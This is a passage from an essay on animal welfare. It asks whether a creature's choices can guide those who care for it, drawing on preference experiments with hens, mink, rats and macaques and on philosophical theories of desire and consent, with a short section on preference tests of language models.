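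Dawkins's view only partly supports going by choice alone. A farmer can apply her definition without any experiential understanding of hens. But a hen with an early infection may keep making the same choices, so to judge its health the farmer needs a good deal of predictive understanding, or a vet who has it.

Birch (2022), in *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?*, objects that Dawkins's definition leaves out what makes welfare matter. His example is a paramecium, a single-celled organism. It can be healthy or unhealthy, and it backs away from strong salt solution, so it can have or lack what it wants in the minimal sense that her definition requires. Yet ignoring what a paramecium wants is not wrong, or at least not nearly as wrong as ignoring what a conscious animal wants.

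Birch thinks the evidence for unconscious emotion is suggestive rather than overwhelming, but good enough to leave scientists unsure whether the signs they rely on track feelings. He is less impressed by the argument that nobody has explained how brains produce consciousness, because if people had to explain that first, they couldn't say that other people are conscious either. He thinks a definition that mentions feelings picks out what matters but makes it hard to measure, and that leaving feelings out makes measurement easier but risks measuring the wrong thing.

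One way to settle this would be to split welfare into "functional welfare", which is Dawkins's version, and "experienced welfare", which is about feelings. Birch advises against the split because he fears that researchers would study the version they can measure and come to assume that it tracks the other.

The disagreement makes fairly little difference to the aquarium keeper, because she has already decided that the octopus counts. Dawkins's two questions are a good guide to what she should check each morning, but they can't help her decide whether to spend her last free hour on the octopus or on the shrimps in the next tank. Governments face that kind of question when they decide which animals to protect. A review of the evidence by Birch and his colleagues led Britain to recognise octopuses and crabs as sentient in a 2022 law. A test of what a crab will give up or endure to get shelter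 couldn't have settled that by itself.

Some scientists treat the two views as the same. *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful* credits Dawkins with the idea that animals with good welfare are healthy and have what they want, and adds that this gives them more positive moods and emotions. That may well be true, but it is an extra claim that Dawkins designed her definition not to require.

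### The same hen on a different day

Choice tests can mislead in several ways, the simplest being that an animal's choice can depend on how hungry it is. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Dawkins offered hens a choice between a cage with a litter floor but no food and a cage with a wire floor and food. The hens normally chose the litter, but they chose the wire if they had gone without food beforehand. Both choices make sense, but a keeper who tested the hens once, when they were well fed, and then housed them permanently in the cage they chose would leave them without food.

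Animals' choices also depend on what they are used to. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Dawkins gave hens continuous access to a battery cage and a large pen and found no preference between them. In another test, hens clearly preferred an outdoor run to a battery cage, but their previous experience strongly influenced the choice. Dawkins, quoted by the Animal Welfare Institute, explains that hens from battery cages preferred the run once they had got used to it. A farmer who watched only their first few choices might have concluded that they preferred the cage. Researchers have found much the same in fish, as reported in the recent paper *Habituation with apparatus and group testing improves assessment of fish preferences*.

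The way a test presents the choice can also affect the result. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981), hens cared more about the floor than about space, and entered cages so small that they could hardly turn round if that was how to get to litter. In *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987), hens trained to work for what they wanted gave litter a low priority compared with a bigger cage. Both experiments found that hens like litter and space, but a farmer who can afford only one would draw opposite conclusions from them about which to provide.

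Sometimes a preference test doesn't measure preference. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. When researchers put the two drinks at opposite ends of a T-shaped maze, the mice visited both ends equally and hardly drank anything. The researchers concluded that the maze was unsuitable for testing this preference, and that the mice were perhaps more interested in the maze than in the drinks. Someone who saw only that experiment would have concluded that the mice had no preference.

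Averages can also mislead. Maia and Volpato (2016), in *A history-based method to estimate animal preference*, put 24 young Nile tilapia individually in a tank with yellow, green, red and blue compartments. They recorded each fish's position every 30 seconds for an hour, on ten consecutive days. An earlier two-day study had found that the species prefers yellow light. But of the 11 fish that ended up preferring a single colour, five preferred red, three green, two yellow and one blue. Many of the fish also varied their choices from day to day, so their method adds up all the days and gives recent ones more weight. Only one fish switched its main preference for good during the experiment.

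Researchers found all these problems by testing more or testing better. They tested hungry hens as well as fed ones, gave birds time to get used to a place, and compared one method with another. None of this required a deeper understanding of what a hen or a fish is like, although it helps to know basic facts, such as that hens get hungry.

Pfefferle and her colleagues provide a current example of careful preference testing. They offer two options at a time, because options affect each other. For example, mice drink more in total when there are more bottles, and people want milk after eating chili. The researchers then test every possible pair. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five drinks make ten pairs and ten drinks make 45. Six rhesus macaques went through all the pairs for five drinks, then repeated them with the bottles swapped, in case a monkey just preferred one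 side.

The researchers use these choices to calculate a "worth" for each drink, and the worths add up to 1. If juice has a worth of 0.6 and water has 0.2, then under the standard model a monkey should choose juice over water three times out of four, because 0.6 is three quarters of their combined worth of 0.8. This formula is equivalent to the one for careless choice, so we can't tell from the worths either whether a monkey has a strong preference or is choosing carefully.

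They also calculate two warning figures. The intransitivity ratio measures how often the choices break the strong axiom by going in a circle. The consensus error measures how poorly the group's ranking fits its individual members. A keeper who has one ranking for a whole colony would want to check the consensus error before changing the water for every animal.

Researchers have also begun to use animals' choices to measure how unpleasant procedures are. In *Choice-based severity scale (CSS)*, Cassidy, Treue and colleagues (2024) let three male macaques choose between doing a simple task on a screen next to their home cage and being taken in a restraining chair to do it in a small dark room. One monkey switched from the cage to the dark room when the researchers changed the kind of drink they gave as a reward. The other two strongly preferred the cage, whatever kind or amount of drink they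 were offered.

Three monkeys is a very small sample, but a score sheet that ranks procedures by how bad they look to people would probably have given all three the same score. However, the laboratory controlled the monkeys' access to fluid on test days, as such laboratories usually do, and a thirsty monkey, like the hungry hens, may accept something it would otherwise refuse.

Some newer tests are meant to measure how living somewhere affects an animal, rather than whether it wants to go there. In one that Dawkins describes, researchers teach an animal that one tone means food and another means a burst of unpleasant noise, then play a tone halfway between. Animals that have been living in conditions they like less are more likely to respond as if the noise were coming. This response reflects a longer period of the animal's life than a single choice does, but as Dawkins and Birch both point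 out, it doesn't show that the animal feels gloomy.

### What the hens weren't offered

In the 1973 experiment that corrected the Brambell Committee, hens chose between kinds of wire. When Dawkins later offered hens litter, they squeezed into tiny cages to get it. The 1973 experiment couldn't reveal this strong preference for litter over wire because it didn't offer litter. Dawkins found it with another choice test, but someone had to think of including litter, and a person who has watched hens scratch and bathe in dust is more likely to think of it.

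Duncan (1978) warned that an animal may only be choosing the lesser of two evils, and that it may not weigh what happens now against what happens later. He gave the example of hens that kept going into trap nests to lay, although the nests shut behind them and held them until someone let them out. Fraser and Matthews (1997) argued more generally that a test has to show what the animal really prefers and how strongly. Even then, they argued, a preference is a good guide to welfare only if the animal can sense and understand what it is choosing between, and doesn't have to weigh a benefit now against harm later.

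Many animals choose things that are bad for them. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues mention that many strongly prefer saccharin, which gives them no energy, and that some prefer alcohol even though it harms their health. *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* gives the more ordinary example of animals with unlimited food that overeat and become obese.

A better choice test wouldn't reveal the harm alcohol does to a rat. If researchers made the rat work harder for alcohol, they would only learn how badly it wants the drink. To see the harm, they need to know what alcohol does to a liver. This predictive understanding of the rat's body is a deeper understanding of the animal, but a vet can have it without any idea of what being drunk is like for a rat.

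An animal that would prefer something doesn't necessarily suffer without it, as Kahnau and colleagues point out in their review, especially if it can easily make do with something else. A mouse that would work for almond milk may be fine with water. The mink's hormones, however, suggest that the animals missed the pool in a way they didn't miss the hay.

### Raised arms and a limp rabbit

When people can't run an experiment, they go by an animal's signals, which they can misread. Nekaris and colleagues (2013) studied a popular online video in which someone tickles a pet slow loris, a small nocturnal primate from Asia. The loris raises its arms above its head, which slow lorises do to defend themselves. They lick a gland on the inside of the upper arm, and its oil mixes with their saliva to make their bite venomous. To many viewers, the loris seemed to be asking for more tickling. The researchers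 read more than 12,000 comments and found that many people thought the animal was adorable and wanted one.

Some owners turn a rabbit onto its back, and it goes limp. They call this "trancing" and often believe the rabbit is relaxed. McBride and colleagues (2006) measured rabbits' heart rate, breathing and stress hormones, watched how they behaved before and after, and concluded that the rabbits were frightened. Many animals go still like this when a predator has caught them.

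Fox (1984), in *Empathy, Humaneness and Animal Welfare*, warned that people who feel for an animal without knowing about its behaviour will misjudge how it is doing. For example, someone who is thirsty in the Sahara may pity a desert animal that doesn't need a drink. People who enjoyed the loris video may have made a similar mistake. They tried to use experiential understanding but drew on their own experience, in which raised arms look like fun on a ticklish child.

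People learned of the mistake about the loris from natural history and the one about rabbits from measurements of the body. Choice tests could have given an earlier warning, without the owners needing to know anything about venom or hormones. The loris's owner could have stopped tickling and seen whether it came back for more, and a rabbit's owner could see whether the rabbit ever returns to the lap where this happens. They would have to give the animal time to recover first, since an animal too frightened to move will stay where it is.

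Even experts find animals' signals hard to read. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* (Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann, 2019) reviews the signs that scientists use to judge how rats and mice feel. Young rats play more in larger cages with more to do, and they stop playing after being restrained for half an hour. But more play doesn't always mean that an animal is doing well, because some kinds of stress also increase it, and young mice may play more if their mothers looked after them badly. A mouse in pain often builds a poorer nest, but an elaborate nest doesn't necessarily mean that the mouse is content, because it could also be cold.

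Calls are a clearer guide to how rats feel than to how mice feel. Rats make calls at around 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, when they play, and calls at around 22 kilohertz after an electric shock to the foot. Part of the evidence that the higher calls signal a good state is that rats find recordings of them rewarding, so the rats' own responses helped to show what the calls meant. Researchers have found no call in mice that separates good states from bad ones so clearly, and someone who assumed that mice work like rats would be listening for a signal that may not exist.

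### Wanting without liking

All the tests so far measure how much an animal *wants* something, meaning how hard it will try to get it. Wanting is different from *liking*, which is the pleasure the animal gets when it has the thing. The two usually go together, but a person can strongly want another cigarette and get very little enjoyment from smoking it.

Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed how suddenly wanting can change. They taught rats that when one lever slid out of the wall, sugar solution would squirt into their mouths, and when another did, the squirt would be about three times as salty as seawater. The rats approached the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that left them badly short of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats rushed up to it and sniffed and nibbled it, much as they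 did with the sugar lever. They did this before any more salt came out, although that lever had only ever brought them a taste they found repulsive.

Nothing the rats remembered about the taste gave them reason to expect pleasure, so a memory of liking it can't explain why they wanted the lever. They would probably have liked the very salty water once they tasted it, though, because rats that are short of salt usually do, and their bodies needed the salt.

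A helper who relied on careful notes of these rats' past behavior would have withheld salt just when they needed it, because they had hated it before. A helper who only watched them that day would have done better. The experiment therefore supports going by an animal's current choices rather than its past ones. A physiologist who knew about the drugs could have predicted the change, but someone without that knowledge could have seen it by watching how the rats responded to the lever.

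An older experiment poses a bigger problem for relying on animals' choices. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so scientists can use these reactions to judge whether a rat likes a taste. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) made rats eat eagerly by using an electrode to stimulate part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. If the rats ate because the stimulation made food taste nicer, they should have licked their lips more when given something sweet during it. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

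If those rats had been tested with Mason's weighted doors, they might well have pushed a heavy weight to reach food they enjoyed no more than before. To tell wanting from enjoyment, Berridge and Valenstein had to watch the rats' faces instead of their choices. This took a deeper understanding of rats than any choice test could provide, including decades of research on their mouth movements.

Dawkins can accept all this, since her definition concerns whether an animal has what it wants, not whether it enjoys it. She also notes that, even in people, both wanting and liking may involve unconscious brain processes. But the gap between wanting and liking is a problem for anyone who gives an animal what it chooses in the hope that the animal will enjoy it. The keeper could measure how much her octopus wants crab by putting heavier and heavier flaps in front of the food, but to find out whether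 the octopus likes crab, she would first have to learn what liking looks like in an octopus.

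## Is it good for a creature to get what it wants, whatever it wants?

Suppose the keeper knows for certain that her octopus wants crab. Desire theorists would say that giving it one does it some good. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood applies this view to people "and other subjects of welfare", and notes that most desire theorists think satisfying a stronger desire does more good. If they are right, the keeper only needs to know what the octopus wants, and how strongly, to follow the rule about choice.

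Philosophers have tested this theory by inventing wants, some of them very strange.

### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), suggested that anyone who thinks a person can want absolutely anything try telling someone, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what for, and the speaker is to reply that they don't want it for anything, they just want it. Anscombe expected the other person to keep looking for something good about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or is delightful in some way, or the speaker wants something to call their own. If the speaker rejects every suggestion, it becomes hard to understand what they mean by "want".

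*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes the principle behind the example, that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong that it has the good feature, but the feature must really be one of the many forms of good. A man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his eczema meets this condition, even if it won't.

Anscombe was explaining what it takes to want something, so her example doesn't settle whether getting a saucer of mud would do anyone any good, but it does show how a helper can go wrong. Suppose a patient who can hardly speak asks his nurse for a saucer of mud. She could easily fetch some from the flowerbed, but she doesn't know what would count as the right mud. He may miss the smell of the river where he used to fish, in which case mud from the flowerbed won't do, or he may want to plant a bean and need more than a saucerful. If she knew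 why he wanted the mud, she could bring the right kind, or find a substitute if there was none. A farmer whose mink want a pool has the same problem, because he doesn't know whether a basin would be enough. The nurse can still bring mud without any evaluative understanding, and it may happen to be what the patient needs.

Nobody can ask an animal what it wants something for, but Anscombe didn't conclude that animals have no wants. She wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and an octopus tugging at the lid of a jar with a crab inside is certainly trying. But some animals' wants resemble wanting a saucer of mud. *A scientific conception of animal welfare that reflects ethical concerns* describes a calf that gets plenty of milk from a bucket but may still have a strong, frustrated desire to suck. As far as anyone can see, the calf has no further purpose in wanting to suck.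 Few people find this baffling, perhaps because they have seen a well-fed baby with a pacifier. Most would think the calf better off with a rubber teat.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, though not in order to hear music, news or anything else. He couldn't see how this state gave him any reason to turn on a radio, even if doing so had no downside. Quinn was arguing about reasons for action, but Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, applies his argument to welfare. If doing something would benefit a person, that person has some reason to do it. So if someone in this state has no reason to turn on radios, turning them on doesn't benefit that person.

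Suppose a friend fills the man's house with radios and switches them off every night, so that the man always has more to turn on. The friend knows exactly what the man will try to do and helps him do it a hundred times a day. It is hard to see what good this does the man.

Someone who asks for mud may have a good reason they haven't mentioned, and a helper who keeps asking may find it. The radio man has no such reason. But a helper who can only observe behaviour might not be able to tell the two apart, and tests like Mason's weighted doors wouldn't help her. If the radio man had to push a weighted door to reach a silent radio, he might push as hard as a mink does for a swim. The weight would measure how strongly his state drives him, but not how much he gains.

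Heathwood borrows another example from Fred Feldman. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears a visitor say that being eaten by one of the dinosaurs would be horrible. She agrees, so she now wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would pay more to satisfy this want than almost any other she has that day, and it stays satisfied all afternoon. Yet her day is no better than it would have been if she hadn't overheard the remark.

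Parfit imagines someone injecting a woman with an addictive drug. From then on, she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant at first, but it becomes extremely painful if she goes more than an hour without the drug. The injections and their effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the person who first injected her gives her all she needs. Every day she now satisfies a strong desire that she didn't have before, so a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that this person has done her a favour. Parfit found that implausible.

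Once she is addicted, though, withholding the drug would be cruel, because she would be in agony within the hour. A helper can therefore do good by satisfying a want even if creating that want did no good. This matters for animals too, because people can change what animals want through breeding and housing, as Franks (2019) points out in *What do animals want?*

### A creature wired to seek what hurts it

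The radio man gains nothing from his radios, but we can also imagine a creature that is harmed by everything it pursues. Matt MacDermott describes one in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The revealed preference orthogonality thesis*. His agent has a mind that experiences a reward signal as pleasure or pain. A wrapper reverses that signal before passing it to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to repeat whatever raises the number it receives. When the agent touches a hot stove, the mind feels pain, the algorithm receives a high number, and the agent learns to touch more hot stoves. MacDermott imagines it doing this "while internally screaming". A helper who saw the agent seeking out hot stoves and turned up the heat would be causing it more pain.

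"Orthogonal" here means that two things can vary independently. MacDermott argues that what a system works towards need not be related to what it experiences as good.

MacDermott's example resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed goals, but it is harder to dismiss as an ordinary creature described differently. He stipulates how his agent works, including that its mind is in pain, so the helper is wrong about a fact.

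A critic could instead object to the stipulation. Some philosophers think a state is pain largely because of what it does, such as making a creature pull away and avoid the same thing next time. The original signal in MacDermott's agent has none of these effects, because the wrapper reverses it before it can affect what the agent learns, so on this view it is unclear why the signal should count as pain. The screaming makes the story more convincing, but it also suggests that some part of the agent is reacting to the stove in the usual way.

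William James gave a reason in 1890 to think that animals aren't like this. If feelings had no influence on behaviour, he argued, burning might as well feel delightful and breathing agonising, since animals would avoid fire and keep breathing anyway. But the things that injure people mostly hurt and the things they need are mostly pleasant, which James took as evidence that feelings help to steer behaviour. If he was right, an animal that keeps returning to something probably isn't in agony when it gets there. His argument relies on natural selection, so it offers no such reassurance about a machine, whose designer could reverse the signal with a misplaced minus sign.

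MacDermott suggests distinguishing kindness towards conscious minds, which comes from our values, from kindness towards agents, which may have more to do with decision theory. For example, agents that help with each other's goals may all achieve more, whatever they feel. Someone who helps for that reason alone is acting more from self-interest than from concern for the other. The keeper wants her octopus to be better off for its own sake, so helping it reach its goals is enough for her only if reaching them is good for it.

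### Counting only what attracts

Heathwood keeps the desire theory but restricts it to certain desires. He begins with a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man has been working indoors all morning and longs for a walk in the country. As he gets up to leave, a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. The man visits the acquaintance with a sinking heart, and says afterwards that he didn't want to go at all. One could reply that he was free to take his walk, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk.

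Heathwood thinks that both statements are true, because "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, and the man wanted most of all to visit his acquaintance. In the other sense, people want what genuinely attracts them, which they find appealing and are at least a little enthusiastic about. Only the walk attracted him. Heathwood argues that only desires in this second sense affect how well someone's life goes.

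This explains why the radio man gains nothing, as long as nothing about a playing radio appeals to him. Lois has no enthusiasm about the absence of dinosaurs, so she doesn't gain from it. Heathwood also applies his theory to someone who secretly craves the last slice of pizza but lets a friend have it. She chose this and would do it again, but she still made a sacrifice. That would be hard to explain if getting what she chose were enough to benefit her.

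The restriction makes a helper's job harder, because a record of choices is mainly evidence of behavioural desires. She can work out from the record how a creature ranks its options, but she may not be able to tell whether the creature is delighted with the top one or merely dislikes it less than the others. Heathwood admits that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but replies that being easy to measure is no sign that a theory of welfare is true.

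However, animals' choices may be a better guide to what attracts them than people's choices are, because animals probably do few things out of duty or principle. Gosling's man acted out of duty, and the person with the pizza thought that giving it up was right. An octopus that passes up a crab is unlikely to be doing so for another octopus's sake.

That still leaves compulsion and habit. Many caged animals pace the same few steps for hours. A pacing mink may be like the radio man, or it may get some relief from pacing, and it would be a mistake to build it a longer track without finding out which. The helper would need evidence other than the mink's choices, such as researchers got by watching rats' mouths to see whether the rats liked what they worked for.

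### Where choices are nearly all there is

Researchers can't observe mouth movements or measure stress hormones in language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms full of letters. One room had letters on the topics the model had named, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. Given a free choice, Claude Sonnet 4 took about 55% of the letters it read from the room with its own topics, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 took only 26%, barely more than chance. Claude Opus 4 still read the most letters on its own topics when that room cost 20 coins to enter and the room of criticism cost two. When entering the room of criticism earned 20 coins and the room of favourite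 topics earned two, both Sonnet models switched to the criticism, although nobody had told them what the coins were for. In a separate experiment, the models' answers to a questionnaire on well-being generally changed when the researchers made irrelevant changes to the instructions, such as asking for a flower after every word. Tagliabue and Dung find the partial agreement between the models' words and choices encouraging, but are uncertain whether they measured welfare or whether the models have any.

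That agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between the minks' pushing and their hormones. Pushing a door and releasing hormones are different kinds of response, so each measurement is a check on the other. A language model learns from the same text both to say that it likes philosophy and to pick the philosophical letters, so it might do both without being attracted to anything.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and made them carry out the tasks they chose. Nearly all the models preferred questions that led to the kind of thing they wrote when they were free to write anything. They also chose the shorter of two jobs more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The order of the options strongly influenced several models, so the researchers corrected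 for it, much as Pfefferle and her colleagues swapped the monkeys' bottles. Wang and colleagues set aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure.

Other researchers are more cautious about how stable these preferences are. Wang and colleagues mention that Yamin and colleagues, in concurrent work, found only moderate coherence in models' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests vary with the prompt's wording and the model's version, and aren't evidence of the kind of stable utility function that welfare economists have in mind. Forcing a choice between two options can also make a model, or a hen in front of two doors, look more decisive than it is. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test that instead let models facing a moral dilemma answer that both actions were equally good or that it depended.

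### The sow and her piglets

Heathwood also discusses a smoker who spends a miserable month giving up cigarettes, then dies of a brain aneurysm that had nothing to do with smoking. All month he did what he most wanted, in the behavioural sense, while craving cigarettes that would never have had time to harm him. He would have been better off smoking. Heathwood explains this by saying that the cigarettes attracted him and giving up didn't. Another explanation is that he wanted to give up only because he didn't know he was about to die.

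Theories of idealised desire build on that second explanation. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what he would want himself to want if he knew everything relevant about himself and his situation and reasoned without error. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

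A friend who wants to help Lonnie needs to know some medicine and to know that he wants to feel better, but she doesn't need to know what milk means to him. When someone has chosen the wrong way to get what they want, as he has, idealisation requires little more than good predictive understanding. A keeper can apply idealisation to an octopus that reaches for a crab she knows is poisonous.

Janssens (2021), in *Animal Business*, an article on companies' responsibilities to animals, gives a harder example, in which someone uses food to lure a hungry sow away from her piglets and then separates them permanently. Janssens calls the sow's choice a "fake preference". She thinks the sow would probably have stayed with her litter and eaten later if the sow had foreseen the consequences. Janssens therefore defines an animal's welfare as the fulfilment of the preferences that this specific animal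 would have if it understood the consequences of its options. She says "this specific animal" because preferences vary between individuals. One dog may love to curl up with its owner's old sweater while the neighbour's dog dislikes the smell.

This case hardly requires a sow to reflect on her life, which she can't do. She already wants both to eat the food and to be with her piglets. She lacks only the knowledge that she won't be able to go back, and an animal can learn something like that from experience. If a farmer shut a sow out for a few minutes each time she came for food, and she then started ignoring the bucket, he would have good evidence of what she wants when she knows about the gate. The sheep in Dawkins's example similarly learned to avoid the place where people had immobilised them.

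Idealisation makes less sense when an animal could never have the relevant knowledge. Brooding octopuses stop hunting and usually die soon after their eggs hatch. In 1977 the biologist Jerome Wodinsky reported that when he removed the optic glands of brooding octopuses, they abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer. It isn't clear whether a fully informed octopus would want this operation. To consider it, she would have to think about her own death and compare it with losing eggs that she would no longer care about after the operation. The keeper couldn't learn how such an octopus would decide from anything real octopuses do. The keeper could ask herself what she would want in the octopus's place, but her answer would be a human's preference.

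People do something similar when they say that a dog would want its vaccination if it understood what the needle was for. The dog would also have to care more about its health next year than about the needle now, and perhaps it wouldn't, so the owner adds that concern herself without saying so. She is probably right to have the dog vaccinated, but she could defend her decision by pointing out that the dog will be healthier, without claiming to know what it would want if it understood.

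Idealising a creature's wants can also produce wants that don't suit the actual creature. Railton held that what is good for someone must be something he would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if he were informed and rational. A sow intelligent enough to fully understand her situation might be bored by mud and straw. Railton's theory partly avoids this problem because it bases the actual sow's good on what the intelligent sow would want for her, but the intelligent sow would still be judging that life from a very different point of view.

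Heathwood rejects idealisation altogether, and the case of the sow doesn't require it. A theory that counts only actual desires can count the ones she will have later. The food satisfies her hunger for an afternoon. If she then spends days calling and searching for her piglets, her strong desire to find them is frustrated the whole time, and luring her away did her more harm than good. To know this, the farmer only has to predict what she will want, which he can do if he has seen other sows separated from their litters.

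On this approach, the sow might be better off overall if she forgot her piglets by evening, but many people would still think that someone had wronged her. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime also made it look as though someone had done Parfit's addict a favour. Heathwood thinks his theory can deal with the addict by counting only desires that involve genuine attraction.

### Does a creature have to explain itself?

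Defenders of plain desire satisfaction think helpers should give other creatures what they want without first asking why, much as a waiter brings customers the soup they order. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) argues that even someone who wants to count blades of grass or collect a giant heap of lint is better off for doing so. He adds the condition that the person must be able to describe the thing in a way that makes its appeal clear to others. Someone who wants lint because it is soft and comes in surprising colours would meet this condition.

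Octopuses and babies can't describe anything, so if Bruckner's condition applied to them, none of their desires would count towards their welfare. Eden Lin's reply, *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, drops the requirement for a description. According to Lin, a desire counts if something about its object attracts or appeals to whoever has it. If the softness of lint appeals to someone, that is why collecting it is good for them, whether or not they can put the appeal into words.

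Lin's version suits animals better and avoids a bias in any test that requires a want to make sense to the helper. The wants that make sense to people are mostly ones they share or can easily imagine having. Dogs roll in dead fish with apparent enthusiasm, though few owners can see the appeal, and an octopus might be just as puzzled by a person running round a park. The Brambell Committee thought hens were better off on heavy mesh than on thin wire, and a test that required hens to explain their preference for thin wire would not have corrected that view.

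Anscombe's principle isn't necessarily biased in this way. It requires a person to see some good in what he wants, but others needn't see it too. A helper who applies the principle, though, has to judge by what she herself considers good. If a creature values something she doesn't consider good, she may conclude that it values nothing. The radio man seems to get nothing from turning on radios because Quinn stipulates that he sees nothing good in it, but the keeper can't be sure that her octopus sees nothing good in what it seems to want.

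If something about crab appeals to the octopus, she can therefore benefit it by giving it crabs, even if she never finds out what that something is. If the octopus is merely disposed to grab crabs, as the radio man is disposed to turn on radios, she has wasted a few crabs. She should be more careful if it keeps going back to something that injures it, such as a heater with a broken guard. It might be getting something from the heater that she can't imagine, but if it isn't, she is letting it get burned for no benefit.

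## Can a creature's yes and no stand in for understanding?

So far, the keeper's one reason to go by what her octopus does is that its behaviour is evidence of what would be good for it. If that were the only reason, she should ignore its choices whenever she had better evidence. People don't usually treat each other like that. A man may know that his neighbour would be healthier without another glass of wine, but he has no right to take it away from her. Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that some animals' choices deserve the same respect. If they are right, a helper can sometimes leave a decision to an animal without working out what is good for it.

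### A surgeon and a refusal

Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation that would save her life. Pepper and Healey, who draw on the philosopher Daniel Groll, think her surgeon shouldn't weigh the years she would gain against her refusal at all. If he treated the refusal as just one reason against operating, he would operate whenever she stood to gain enough years. But the patient has authority over the decision, so he can't justify overriding her refusal by appealing to her own good. Even if the operation would be better for her, he would wrong her by performing it.

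This kind of authority excludes only reasons about the patient's own good. If she had a dangerous infection, the surgeon could still consider the risk to other people.

According to Pepper and Healey, an animal has the same authority over part of its life if it meets two conditions. Its interest in deciding the matter for itself must be strong enough to place duties on others, and the animal must be competent to decide.

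Pepper and Healey illustrate the first test with Esther, a 650-pound pig who lives in a house with people. She likes to root around in the garden, play with her toys and lie in the sun. She often knows better than her companions what she would enjoy, and it would frustrate her if they kept overruling her. These are reasons to let her decide, since she will probably be happier if she does. Pepper and Healey also make the more controversial claim that having control over her day is part of a good life for Esther, whether or not it makes her happier.

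Alasdair Cochrane, who writes about animal rights, denies that animals have an interest in control for its own sake, because he thinks this interest depends on being able to reflect on how one wants to live and plan accordingly. Healey and Pepper (2025) reply in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* that adults have a right to decide many things that have little to do with a plan of life, such as whether to eat a third chocolate bar or let someone touch them. They follow Seana Shiffrin, who argues that people should have some control over their experience because they are the ones who have to live through it, a reason that also applies to Esther.

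The chocolate bar is a weaker example than the touching. Most parents would take a third chocolate bar away from a three-year-old without thinking they had wronged her, which suggests that an adult's right to eat it depends on something a small child lacks. But many would hesitate to make her sit on an uncle's lap against her will, even though she has no plan of life that this would disrupt. When Esther doesn't want people to push her about, her claim is more like the child's objection to the lap.

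Competence, the second test, depends on the decision. A patient may be competent to decide whether to take a mild sedative but not to choose between complicated treatments. In medicine, people usually count as competent if they can understand and reason about the relevant information, and communicate a choice that reflects their values. Pepper and Healey think a cat can do something similar when it chooses between a warm kitchen and the snow. It knows what both are like and shows its choice by going to one. It can't reflect on its values, but it treats some things as good for it and others as bad.

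They add that wild animals couldn't survive without understanding the world around them. But survival may not require that much understanding. An animal can avoid cliffs by inherited instinct, without any idea of what a fall would do to it. Its instincts may also not help with dangers its ancestors never met, such as traffic.

### Getting into the car

Mark Rowlands has suggested that a dog consents to a walk when it responds eagerly to the offer, and withdraws its consent if it sits down and refuses to move because the day is too hot. Other philosophers deny that animals can consent, because nobody can give them the information they would need. Pepper and Healey think a dog often knows all it needs to about a walk, but still can't consent to one, because it would have to know that it has rights and can waive them, and intend to waive one.

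Pepper and Healey argue that consenting takes more than showing what one wants. They give the example of a patient who wants an operation but refuses it for religious reasons. He may even hope that the doctor will overrule him, but she still isn't allowed to operate. Similarly, a dog doesn't consent just by showing what it wants.

Assent is less demanding than consent. In Pepper and Healey's example, Karen's dog Jay knows what going in the car involves. When she asks him to get in and he does, he assents to the trip. He also assents to being brushed if he lets her do it without much resistance. He doesn't have to enjoy it, just as people can consent to dental treatment they don't enjoy. A lack of enthusiasm usually isn't enough for dissent, but struggling, hiding or refusing to go along can be. If Jay has the right to decide whether Karen brushes him, she wrongs him by carrying on while he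 dissents.

Jay's assent makes it permissible for Karen to go ahead only if he gives it voluntarily and understands enough about what he is agreeing to. To give it voluntarily, he needs a real chance to refuse, and Karen mustn't threaten him with violence or deprivation. She must also have a justified belief that he understands enough.

Pepper and Healey say that she probably gets this belief from familiarity. Karen and Jay have taken trips together, so Karen knows that Jay knows an open passenger door means a trip. A stranger wouldn't know this about Jay. Someone who meets an unfamiliar dog can crouch down and let it come over for a sniff before touching it, but shouldn't assume that it likes whatever other dogs like. The helper needs more evidence when more is at stake. A horse that stands still while someone strokes it may have assented to the stroking, but not to carrying a rider.

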